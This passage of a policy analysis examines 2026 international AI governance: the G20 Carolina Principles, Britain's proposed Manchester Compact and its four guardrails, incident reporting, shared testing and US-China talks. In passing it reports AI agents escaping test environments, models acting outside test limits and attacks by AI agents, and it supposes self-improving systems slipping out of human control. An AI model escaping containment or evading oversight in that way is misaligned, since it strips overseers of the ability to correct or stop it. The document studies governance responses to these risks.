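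G20 documents have left out such disputes before. Turobov (2025), in *The G20s Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, analysed 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found no language of competition, race or rivalry in their treatment of AI governance. Turobov takes this as a sign that the G20 has built real cooperation. But the United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in 2022, and the G20 documents of the next two years still contained no such language. Their wording is therefore better evidence of what diplomats can agree to publish than of what governments do.

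Henna Virkkunen, the EU's representative and its commissioner responsible for technology, agreed to the text but told Bloomberg after the meeting that AI was also creating new threats, such as the recent attacks by AI agents, and that governments should prepare for them together. The text mentions neither these threats nor joint preparation for them.

The principles show that the United States could set the agenda when it held the presidency. Less than a year after Johannesburg, ministers from many of the same governments discussed commercialisation and the cost of regulation, and none insisted on a passage about dangerous models. American allies accepted that omission but made no binding commitment to regulate less.

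### How Burnham came to want a global agreement

Burnham did not arrive in office with this plan. Shortly before he became prime minister, Manthorpe's *Andy Burnham's AI Question* found that AI was not a priority for him. But his advisers intended to move away from a "US-centric model" of AI strategy, according to a Financial Times report quoted by UnHerd (2026). UnHerd objected that Britain had few alternatives, because the United States and China dominate the industry.

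Pressure for an international agreement grew after the summer's incidents and warnings from AI company researchers. On 9 September Darren Jones, a former Labour minister, wrote to Burnham and the heads of the UN and the OECD to call for a treaty on the development of superintelligence, according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'*. Burnham has not proposed a treaty.

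On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that he would put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency. B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026) reports that he wanted common global principles and standards to provide transparency and access, so that governments could prepare for risks and ensure safe development. He also said that governments, rather than technology companies, should take the biggest decisions about AI (Koopman, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*, 2026).

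Burnham did not present this as a break with Washington. In the same speech he announced an AI defence partnership with the United States (Stan, 2026, *'Rise to this moment'*). He offered Britain as what Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, calls an "honest broker". Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked developers to hold new models back from AISI. It is hard for Britain to act as a broker when the United States, one of the parties, can decide what AISI is able to examine.

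### The letter and the four guardrails

Burnham's language became much more urgent in late November. On Saturday the 28th he spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about their research findings. The next day AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, signed a four-page letter to him about the growing risks. At his request, the institute published it on Monday the 30th as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

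That Monday Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He said AI development might soon involve few humans or none, because AI systems could improve themselves in ways that people might not understand or be able to control. He called this process, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, a "dangerous tipping point".

His proposed response is the Manchester Compact, which he wants the G20 to agree during Britain's presidency. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails" as its basis:

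- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about what they know of the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept away from bad actors.

The guardrails are topics for negotiation. Burnham has not said which models they would cover, what would count as an incident, who would choose the independent experts, or what would happen to a developer that refused a check. None of the guardrails forbids the self-improvement he warned about. A company could let one model design the next and still comply, as long as people could monitor the work and stop it.

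AISI is supposed to supply some of the missing detail in its proposals for international standards, which it was due to publish before the Miami summit. A standard could turn "quick to report incidents" into a requirement that officials can check, for example by making developers tell their government within 24 hours whenever a model escapes from a test environment.

### The two texts side by side

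| Subject | Manchester Compact, as proposed on 30 November | Carolina Principles and ministerial statement, 2 September |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | People can detect failures and intervene | Nothing on control, though ministers want "human-centric" adoption |
| Openness | Developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly | No disclosure of risks or incidents, only voluntary sharing of knowledge |
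| Independent checks | Outside experts examine how developers manage risks | Supervised testing, mainly to bring products to market sooner |
| Beneficial use | Science and medicine, with protection against bad actors | Growth, jobs and public services, with nothing specific on deliberate misuse |
| New rules | Common international standards for frontier AI | Existing sector rules first, and new ones only for gaps |
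| Cost of delay | Not among the guardrails | One factor for governments to consider |
| Who decides | Governments together | Each member, under its own laws |

The two texts mostly deal with different problems. The G20 ministers' Carolina Principles are about getting useful products to market, while Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact is about preventing the most powerful models from causing a disaster. Britain supports both, and a government can do so without contradicting itself.

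British negotiators can even use the American text. Loss of control over an AI system is clearly a "novel consideration", so a rule about it would fit the aim of regulating only where existing law falls short. The ministers also promised to promote performance-based international standards through standards organisations. AISI is a government body rather than a standards organisation, but Britain could take its proposals to one.

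The last row of the table shows where the texts conflict. A Compact that sets common aims and leaves each country to pass its own rules would respect the sovereignty clause, but an international inspectorate with the power to enter a laboratory in California would violate it. Burnham has not proposed an inspectorate, perhaps because he knows the United States would reject it.

### Which guardrails could Washington accept?

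American policy had moved towards parts of the British list by November, when the White House was already demanding incident reports and Trump said he didn't mind guardrails. Helberg had also been open to working with other countries on cybersecurity. Incident reporting is therefore the most promising of the four, at least for cyberattacks.

But the White House wanted developers to report to the United States, and the Compact would presumably have them inform other governments too. A report about a model's hacking abilities might help an attacker if it leaked. American officials would be especially reluctant to share such a report with China, which is also in the G20.

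Independent checks are likely to be harder, because Washington reportedly withheld models even from AISI in September. Burnham has since offered the institute's expertise to other countries to help keep frontier models safe. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, and note that ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. But an international system of checks based on AISI would also depend on the companies' goodwill unless governments gave the examiners legal rights of access.

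### From Miami to November 2027

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Before 14 December 2026 | AISI due to publish details of proposed international standards |
| 14 December 2026 | Miami summit, where leaders are due to adopt the Carolina Principles |
| Later in December 2026 | Britain takes over the presidency |
| 2027 | Negotiations on technical standards and the Compact |
| November 2027 | Leaders' summit, where Britain hopes to agree the Compact |

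Britain will have about eleven months, which is enough time to write a declaration, since ministers agreed the Carolina Principles within nine months of the start of America's G20 presidency. Agreeing technical standards for testing frontier models will take much more work, because researchers still disagree about what some of the tests measure.

The Miami summit will also give an early sign of American intentions. If Trump's officials add the missing clause on new regulators to the leaders' text, Burnham will have to decide, two weeks after calling for independent checks, whether to sign it. If the leaders adopt the ministers' wording unchanged, he can sign and continue with his plan, though American diplomats could still cite the sovereignty clause against him throughout 2027.

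### Views on the Compact's chances

Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, the last British prime minister to chair the G20. Enikos's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis, explains that Burnham hopes to bring rich countries together on AI as Brown did on financial regulation after the 2008 crisis.

At their 2009 London summit, G20 leaders set up the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial regulators but cannot bind them. Its recommendations have still influenced banking rules around the world, so a similar body for AI might be useful even if it were not a global regulator.

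Brown had large advantages that Burnham lacks, however. Banks had already failed in several countries, so every leader in London had seen the damage, whereas Burnham is asking governments to act before a comparable disaster. The United States also wanted stronger financial regulation and supported the new board, but it has spent 2026 arguing against new institutions. Most G20 countries had large banks of their own to regulate, while the companies Burnham most needs to influence are nearly all in the United States and China.

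Politico's analysis lists obstacles in Washington and Beijing, warnings from technology companies, a tight schedule and disagreement within the British government. Burnham admitted that he at first needed persuading to give AI its own cabinet minister. Some of his more technically minded colleagues used WhatsApp to mock his remark that he was astonished by how much the subject had grown in importance during his four months in office. A prime minister so new to the subject may find it harder to convince other leaders that he will keep working on it.

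A week before Burnham took office, Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) advised Britain to develop national strengths and alliances that give it leverage as a middle power. Burnham's offer of AISI's expertise to other countries fits this advice, but his plan to reach an international agreement before passing a British AI law fits it less well. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) notes that MPs are pressing for stronger oversight at home.

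The G20 works by consensus, so either the United States or China could block the Compact or remove its strongest parts. If that happens, Britain could settle for a vague text that everyone signs, as ministers did in Chapel Hill, or pursue a stronger one with a "coalition of the willing", the phrase in Enikos's headline. A coalition would have some members ready, since the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models in September. But it might not include the United States or China, where companies build the strongest models.

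A weak text seems the most likely result in November 2027. Britain wants an agreement named after the city region Burnham used to run, so it will find it difficult to accept having no agreement at all. This is a reason to judge the Compact by whether it gives anyone a right to examine a model, rather than by the number of signatures.

### The four questions for both texts

The Carolina Principles changed G20 ministers' joint statements on emerging technologies, but no member is known to have changed a law because of them. The Manchester Compact does not exist yet, though British policy has already changed. Burnham had no plan for a global AI agreement when he took office, but by the end of November he had made one a central aim of his G20 presidency.

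The G20 ministers moved a little closer to the American position in September, mainly by endorsing the use of existing rules and leaving out the risks of frontier models. They did not join the United States in opposing new regulators. Burnham moved Britain away from Washington on global standards, but his calls for incident reports and early warning of risks resemble what the White House was demanding from developers by October, although he wants to share the information more widely.

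The Carolina Principles exist because the United States proposed them and spent months negotiating them. It relied on its G20 presidency, and no evidence has emerged that it threatened anyone. Other members probably contributed many of the qualifications that made the text easy to sign. American policy did not produce the Compact, which Burnham attributes to the speed of AI progress and to what AISI and the developers told him. The November attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he thought AI had probably assisted, also gave him a domestic reason.

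The Carolina Principles are not binding, and Burnham's guardrails are still proposals. Even if every G20 leader signs the Compact, it will probably be a political statement that needs national laws to give it force, and Britain has not passed one.

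## How differences between allies affect coordination on AI risk

Many differences between allies' AI laws do little harm abroad. If Canada regulates hiring software more loosely than France, the people harmed are mostly Canadian job applicants. But an AI agent that escapes its developer's control can attack computers in any country, and a criminal can use a model developed on another continent. Every government therefore depends partly on other countries' rules to protect it from these risks.

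Few governments have frontier AI developers in their own countries to regulate. Tanner and colleagues cite the UN scientific panel's finding that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. An agreement on loss of control or misuse therefore needs both countries, or some of the most capable developers could ignore it. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists failures in both countries, in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot acted outside the limits of their tests in 2026.

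The United States and China both have little reason to sign a treaty restraining their AI industries. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026) argues that the United States gains nothing from doing by treaty what it could do by domestic law, and that China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights.

America's allies have some influence because they are large markets for American models and have chip machinery and, in AISI, testing skill that Washington lacks. Differences between the allies weaken this influence more in some joint efforts than in others.

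### Shared tests and evidence

Governments that share test results can avoid repeating one another's work and can check alarming findings, but only if their tests are comparable. In a hypothetical example, a model breaks into a practice network in 20% of its attempts. An institute that gives it one attempt has a 20% chance of recording a break-in, while one that gives it ten independent attempts has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of recording at least one. After testing the same model on the same task, the first institute might report that it is probably safe and the second that it is dangerous.

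The international network of AI safety institutes exists largely to prevent such confusion. Its members come from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the EU. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they dropped "safety" from its name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

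The United States stayed in the network and hosted the San Diego meeting. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses CAISI, wrote in February that the centre would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" and for rigorous measurement in the network.

The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, around the time they completed their first guide to good practice, which builds on an earlier NIST document. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide covers how to choose a test, keep settings and scoring comparable, and draw out a model's full abilities. The EU, which has a binding AI law, and the United States, which has no general one, could therefore agree on how to measure a model while disagreeing about what a developer must do with the result.

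The guide's common testing method does not give an institute access to a model. Allies can share results that are too dangerous to publish only if they trust one another to protect them, and a common method cannot create that trust. Canada's institute argued in a companion article for as much openness as possible, but would withhold data on biological weapons or hacking that an attacker could use.

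Differences in what the institutes test do little harm and can help. One institute might specialise in biology and another in how models behave in Korean or Swahili. Duplication also has some value, because if every ally relied on AISI, they would all lose their evidence whenever AISI lost early access to a model, as it did in September 2026.

Governments also need a common summary of the research. The Bletchley summit commissioned one, the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. The United States backed the first full edition in January 2025 but reportedly declined to back the second in February 2026. Other governments can still use the report, and its influence extends beyond American allies. Tanner and colleagues describe a forum where experts noted that the report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) appear in Chinese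 AI law. The lack of American backing matters more in negotiations, because US officials can more easily dispute a finding their government has not endorsed.

### Compatible incident reports

A fault that appears once in each of six countries looks like an isolated accident to each government. If the six compared reports, they might see that the same model version had failed in the same way every time. The comparison would work only if the reports recorded the same basic facts and the law allowed officials to share them.

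Different definitions of an incident can also make comparisons between countries misleading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI agents escape their test environments 12 times a year in each of two countries and cause damage twice in each. The first country records two incidents because it counts only those that cause damage, while the second records 12 because it also counts near misses. Anyone who compared the totals would think the problem was six times as bad in the second country, and its government might regret asking for fuller reports.

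Allies have not agreed on how to define an AI incident. The EU asks for reports of serious incidents, British ministers also want reports of near misses, and the White House left the term undefined. By contrast, New York and California coordinated their definitions because incompatible methods would make it hard to compare risks across jurisdictions, according to Tanner and colleagues. The G7 could base a wider agreement on the OECD's classification of AI incidents. Officials working on the G7's voluntary reporting framework have encouraged its adoption, though the G7 leaders did not mention the framework in their June 2026 texts.

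Allies can differ much more on fines, deadlines and which agency receives a report. If Britain requires a first report within 24 hours and another country allows 72, a developer can send both the same report within 24 hours. The longer deadline is dangerous only if an attack can spread within 72 hours. A country that imposes no fines can still contribute useful reports if companies send them.

### When strict rules drive a developer away

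The race to the bottom that the EU warned of in Geneva would begin if governments weakened their rules to attract companies. How easily a company can escape a rule depends on what the rule covers. A developer can avoid a country's rules on training by training its models elsewhere. Rules on sales apply to any developer with customers in the country, even if its headquarters are abroad, so it has to comply or stop selling there.

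The choice depends on the sums involved. In this invented example, a developer makes a profit of $600 million a year from one model before paying for any regulation. It makes $50 million of this in country A, $100 million in country B, $100 million in country C and the rest elsewhere. Country A then requires outside tests and stronger safeguards, which cause the model to refuse more requests. The developer has the three options familiar from the Brussels effect:

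- **Withdraw.** It loses the $50 million from A but has no new costs.
- **Comply locally.** It sells a separate version in A. The tests cost $30 million a year and maintaining the extra version costs $40 million, so it would spend $70 million to keep $50 million.
- **Comply everywhere.** It sells the stricter version worldwide. It still pays $30 million for the tests but has no second version to maintain. However, customers elsewhere dislike the extra refusals, which costs it 10% of its $550 million profit outside A. The total cost is $85 million.

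The developer withdraws from country A. If country B then adopts the same rule, $150 million is at stake, and the developer can serve both countries with one separate version for the same $70 million. If country C adopts it too, the stricter version becomes worth selling everywhere.

| Countries with the rule | Profit there | Profit there minus cost of complying locally | Profit there minus cost of complying everywhere | Best choice |
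|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50m | −$20m | −$35m | Withdraw |
| A and B | $150m | $80m | $75m | Comply locally |
| A, B and C | $250m | $180m | $185m | Comply everywhere |

The developer can comply with the rule by making a separate version for the countries that have it or by selling the stricter version worldwide. The first option adds the cost of a separate version, and the second loses profit in countries without the rule. The developer chooses whichever costs less, but withdraws if that cost plus the cost of the tests exceeds its profit in countries with the rule. When a second ally adopts the rule, the developer has more profit to lose by withdrawing. Selling the stricter version worldwide also costs it less, because fewer of its customers live in countries without the rule.

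The result changes if B writes a strict rule that differs from A's. If one version can satisfy both countries but each requires its own tests, the developer spends $60 million on tests and $40 million on the version. It still sells in both countries, but it keeps $50 million of the $150 million instead of $80 million. If the two rules conflict, the developer needs a separate version for each country. Country A's version would again cost $70 million to protect $50 million, so the developer sells only in B. Allies can avoid duplicate tests by accepting each other's results, even if their fines and regulators differ, but they can remove a conflict only by changing one of the rules.

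Real developers have other considerations. A company might leave A even if leaving loses it money, to discourage B from copying the rule, or stay at a loss because it expects A's market to grow. Its customers in A might switch to Chinese open models, which they can run on their own computers and which A would find harder to regulate. A strict rule could then leave A with less safe models than before. Participants in the forum that Tanner and colleagues describe said some companies have already turned to Chinese models when American ones were less accessible or affordable.

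The safety benefit also depends on which option the developer chooses. If it complies only locally, a criminal abroad can use the less strict version to attack a hospital in A. Selling the stricter version everywhere would reduce that risk, but it would not stop an agent from escaping before the model goes on sale, as happened in the summer of 2026. Preventing such escapes takes rules on how developers build and test models, which only the United States or China can readily enforce on most frontier developers.

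Lenient rules in one ally therefore do the most harm when that ally's market is large enough to change a developer's decision. In the example, if C refused to adopt the rule, the weaker version would stay on sale in most of the world. If a country worth $1 million to the developer refused, it would make almost no difference.

### A joint position towards China

Allies need to agree on China policy mainly when several of them can sell the same thing. ASML has no rival for its most advanced machines, so the Dutch government can stop their sale to China whatever Japan does. But if Dutch, Japanese and American companies all make competing tools, any one of them can supply what the others withhold. The countries that restricted exports would then lose sales without slowing China down much.

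US chip policy is also hard for allies to follow because it keeps changing. In November 2026, Washington still allowed Nvidia to sell China its second-tier H200 chip under licence. On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to restrict China's access further, including to chips in foreign data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An ally with such data centres may now have to consider who uses them, even if it has no chip export controls of its own.

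Allies can disagree about their own AI laws without weakening export controls. A Dutch export licence has the same effect on a Chinese chip factory whether or not the EU delays its rules on hiring software. The allies have also been fairly united in staying out of China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization. In July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it, but participants in the expert forum noted that none was Western and said the organisation had made no clear commitments.

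### US-China talks without the allies

While allies worked out how to deal with China, the United States began talking to it directly. The delegations had been mismatched at the previous official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* explains that Washington sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. No official AI dialogue took place for the next two years, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026).

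Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that the two sides would set up a protocol for keeping the most powerful models from criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors. On 20 September Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, proposed that the two countries warn each other about AI incidents, but he kept chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). By the end of that week both governments had announced a channel for incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI.

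Bessent also expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The network of institutes does similar work. The Trump administration was planning to discuss pre-release testing with its main rival within weeks of reportedly asking American developers to keep new models from Britain's testers. However, it had not offered to give China any models.

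When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on its security risks (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). The next day, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Nine months earlier, neither country had signed the A Coruña declaration, which affirmed a similar principle. The United States, at least, may have objected to the forum or to the declaration's more specific commitments rather than to the principle.

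The new incident channel may have little effect. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements do not specify who will staff it or what should happen after a warning. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that talks between leaders produce "a channel rather than a process" unless each country has agencies that can test models, set thresholds and follow up. The United States had such an agency in CAISI but spent much of 2026 reducing its influence. The governments had planned another session of the dialogue for November, but AsiaOne's report on the results of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention one.

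In *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, García Herrero (2026) complains that the rest of the world, including Europe, "is not part of the conversation". This exclusion could matter in an emergency. If a Chinese developer lost control of a model, Beijing could warn Washington quickly, but the announced terms do not commit Washington to pass the warning on to London or Tokyo. Allies also cannot ensure that the talks cover the risks they care about most.

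Even so, allies would benefit from anything that made an accident less likely in either country, and two governments can usually agree faster than twenty. Brookings treats the expansion of the talks to other countries as one of the open questions. Allies that wanted to join later would have a better case if they shared a definition of an incident and had test results that both powers found useful.

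### Would light rules keep the United States involved?

Allies could seek only rules that Washington can accept. A modest agreement that covered OpenAI and Anthropic could prevent more harm than a strict one that covered neither. Participants in the expert forum agreed that American involvement would improve any multilateral body's chances of progress. The institutes' network is the best example of this approach so far, since its members dropped "safety" from the name, kept the United States in the group and produced a common guide.

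The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* advises European officials to present joint work as action on catastrophic risk, cybersecurity, privacy or children's safety rather than as "AI safety", a term that has become politically contentious in the United States. It also suggests working with state agencies in California and New York. This advice mostly concerns wording, topics and partners, so Europe could follow it without weakening its laws.

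Weaker laws have been a poor way to secure American cooperation. Britain has no AI law, yet its AISI lost early access to a model. Washington opened talks with China even though China has binding rules for chatbots. The American government seems to cooperate on AI risk when another country has something Washington needs or fears. A light rule may help Washington accept a particular text, but an ally that can offer only light rules has little to trade.

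### Could middle powers act without Washington?

Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that middle powers increasingly see a need to cooperate and that Britain should help them do so. The closest thing to a shared programme is the call for mandatory testing that 21 leaders and the Commission made in September. Middle powers wouldn't need American consent to set common conditions for selling a model, accept one another's test results or pool incident reports. As the example of countries A, B and C suggests, by acting together they could keep a developer that would leave any one of them if it acted alone.

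Acting first might also make a wider agreement easier. Governments that did so could learn which tests work and which reporting forms companies can fill in. If the United States later wanted rules, perhaps after a change of president, it could join a working system instead of negotiating a new one. Britain's proposed Manchester Compact could start with the governments willing to act first if the G20 cannot agree on it.

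Coordination is difficult mainly because these countries depend on the models they want to regulate. Wilkinson and colleagues think that anxiety about access to frontier technology has made middle powers less willing to govern it strictly. Participants in the expert forum said that after the June 2026 export controls, many Pax Silica members wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models. A government seeking that reassurance may hesitate to join a coalition that Washington dislikes.

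Washington could also prevent a developer from complying by barring it from giving the model to foreign testers. No version could then meet the rule in A, B and C, and the developer would have to give up all $250 million. This would help the coalition by giving the developer a strong reason to lobby Washington. But customers in the three countries would have no access to the model in the meantime, and their governments might give way first.

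Chip machinery is an even less precise means of pressure. If the Dutch government withheld ASML's machines to influence American AI policy, it would first hurt chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea, whose governments might otherwise support the coalition. American developers could keep using the chips they already had. A coalition of middle powers is therefore better suited to improving the safety of the products its members buy than to controlling what happens inside American and Chinese laboratories.

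### Will it take a crisis?

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that governments can reach a strong global agreement in normal times. They expect rapid progress only when inaction becomes too damaging, for example after AI failures freeze financial markets or a developer loses control of a system. A crisis leaves less time for decisions and makes it harder for a single government to block them. Experts had long understood the danger of nuclear accidents, but governments agreed on new international safety norms only after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986.

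The incidents of summer 2026 partly support this argument. Within months, the EU sent questions to developers, Britain proposed new powers, the United States demanded incident reports, and the US-China channel opened. None of these was a global agreement with binding duties. Supporters of the crisis view can say the incidents were too small. But the responses also suggest governments can take useful steps after a warning, without waiting for a catastrophe.

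A real crisis could also make cooperation harder. Wilkinson and colleagues cite the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a cautionary example. Mathis (2026) reports in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?* that American and Chinese leaders already tend to see each other as the problem. If a Chinese model shut down American hospitals, Washington might retaliate before anyone knew whether the attack was deliberate. And if people could not regain control of the system, governments would have no later chance to apply the lessons.

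Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that governments prepare before a crisis by drafting treaties, agreeing on unacceptable risks, giving safety institutes formal powers to use in an emergency and developing ways to shut models down. They also found that governments respond best to a crisis when they can use existing institutions and expertise. Middle powers could do much of this work before the United States or China agreed to a treaty. The most useful preparations might be fairly routine, such as a common incident form and an up-to-date contact list.
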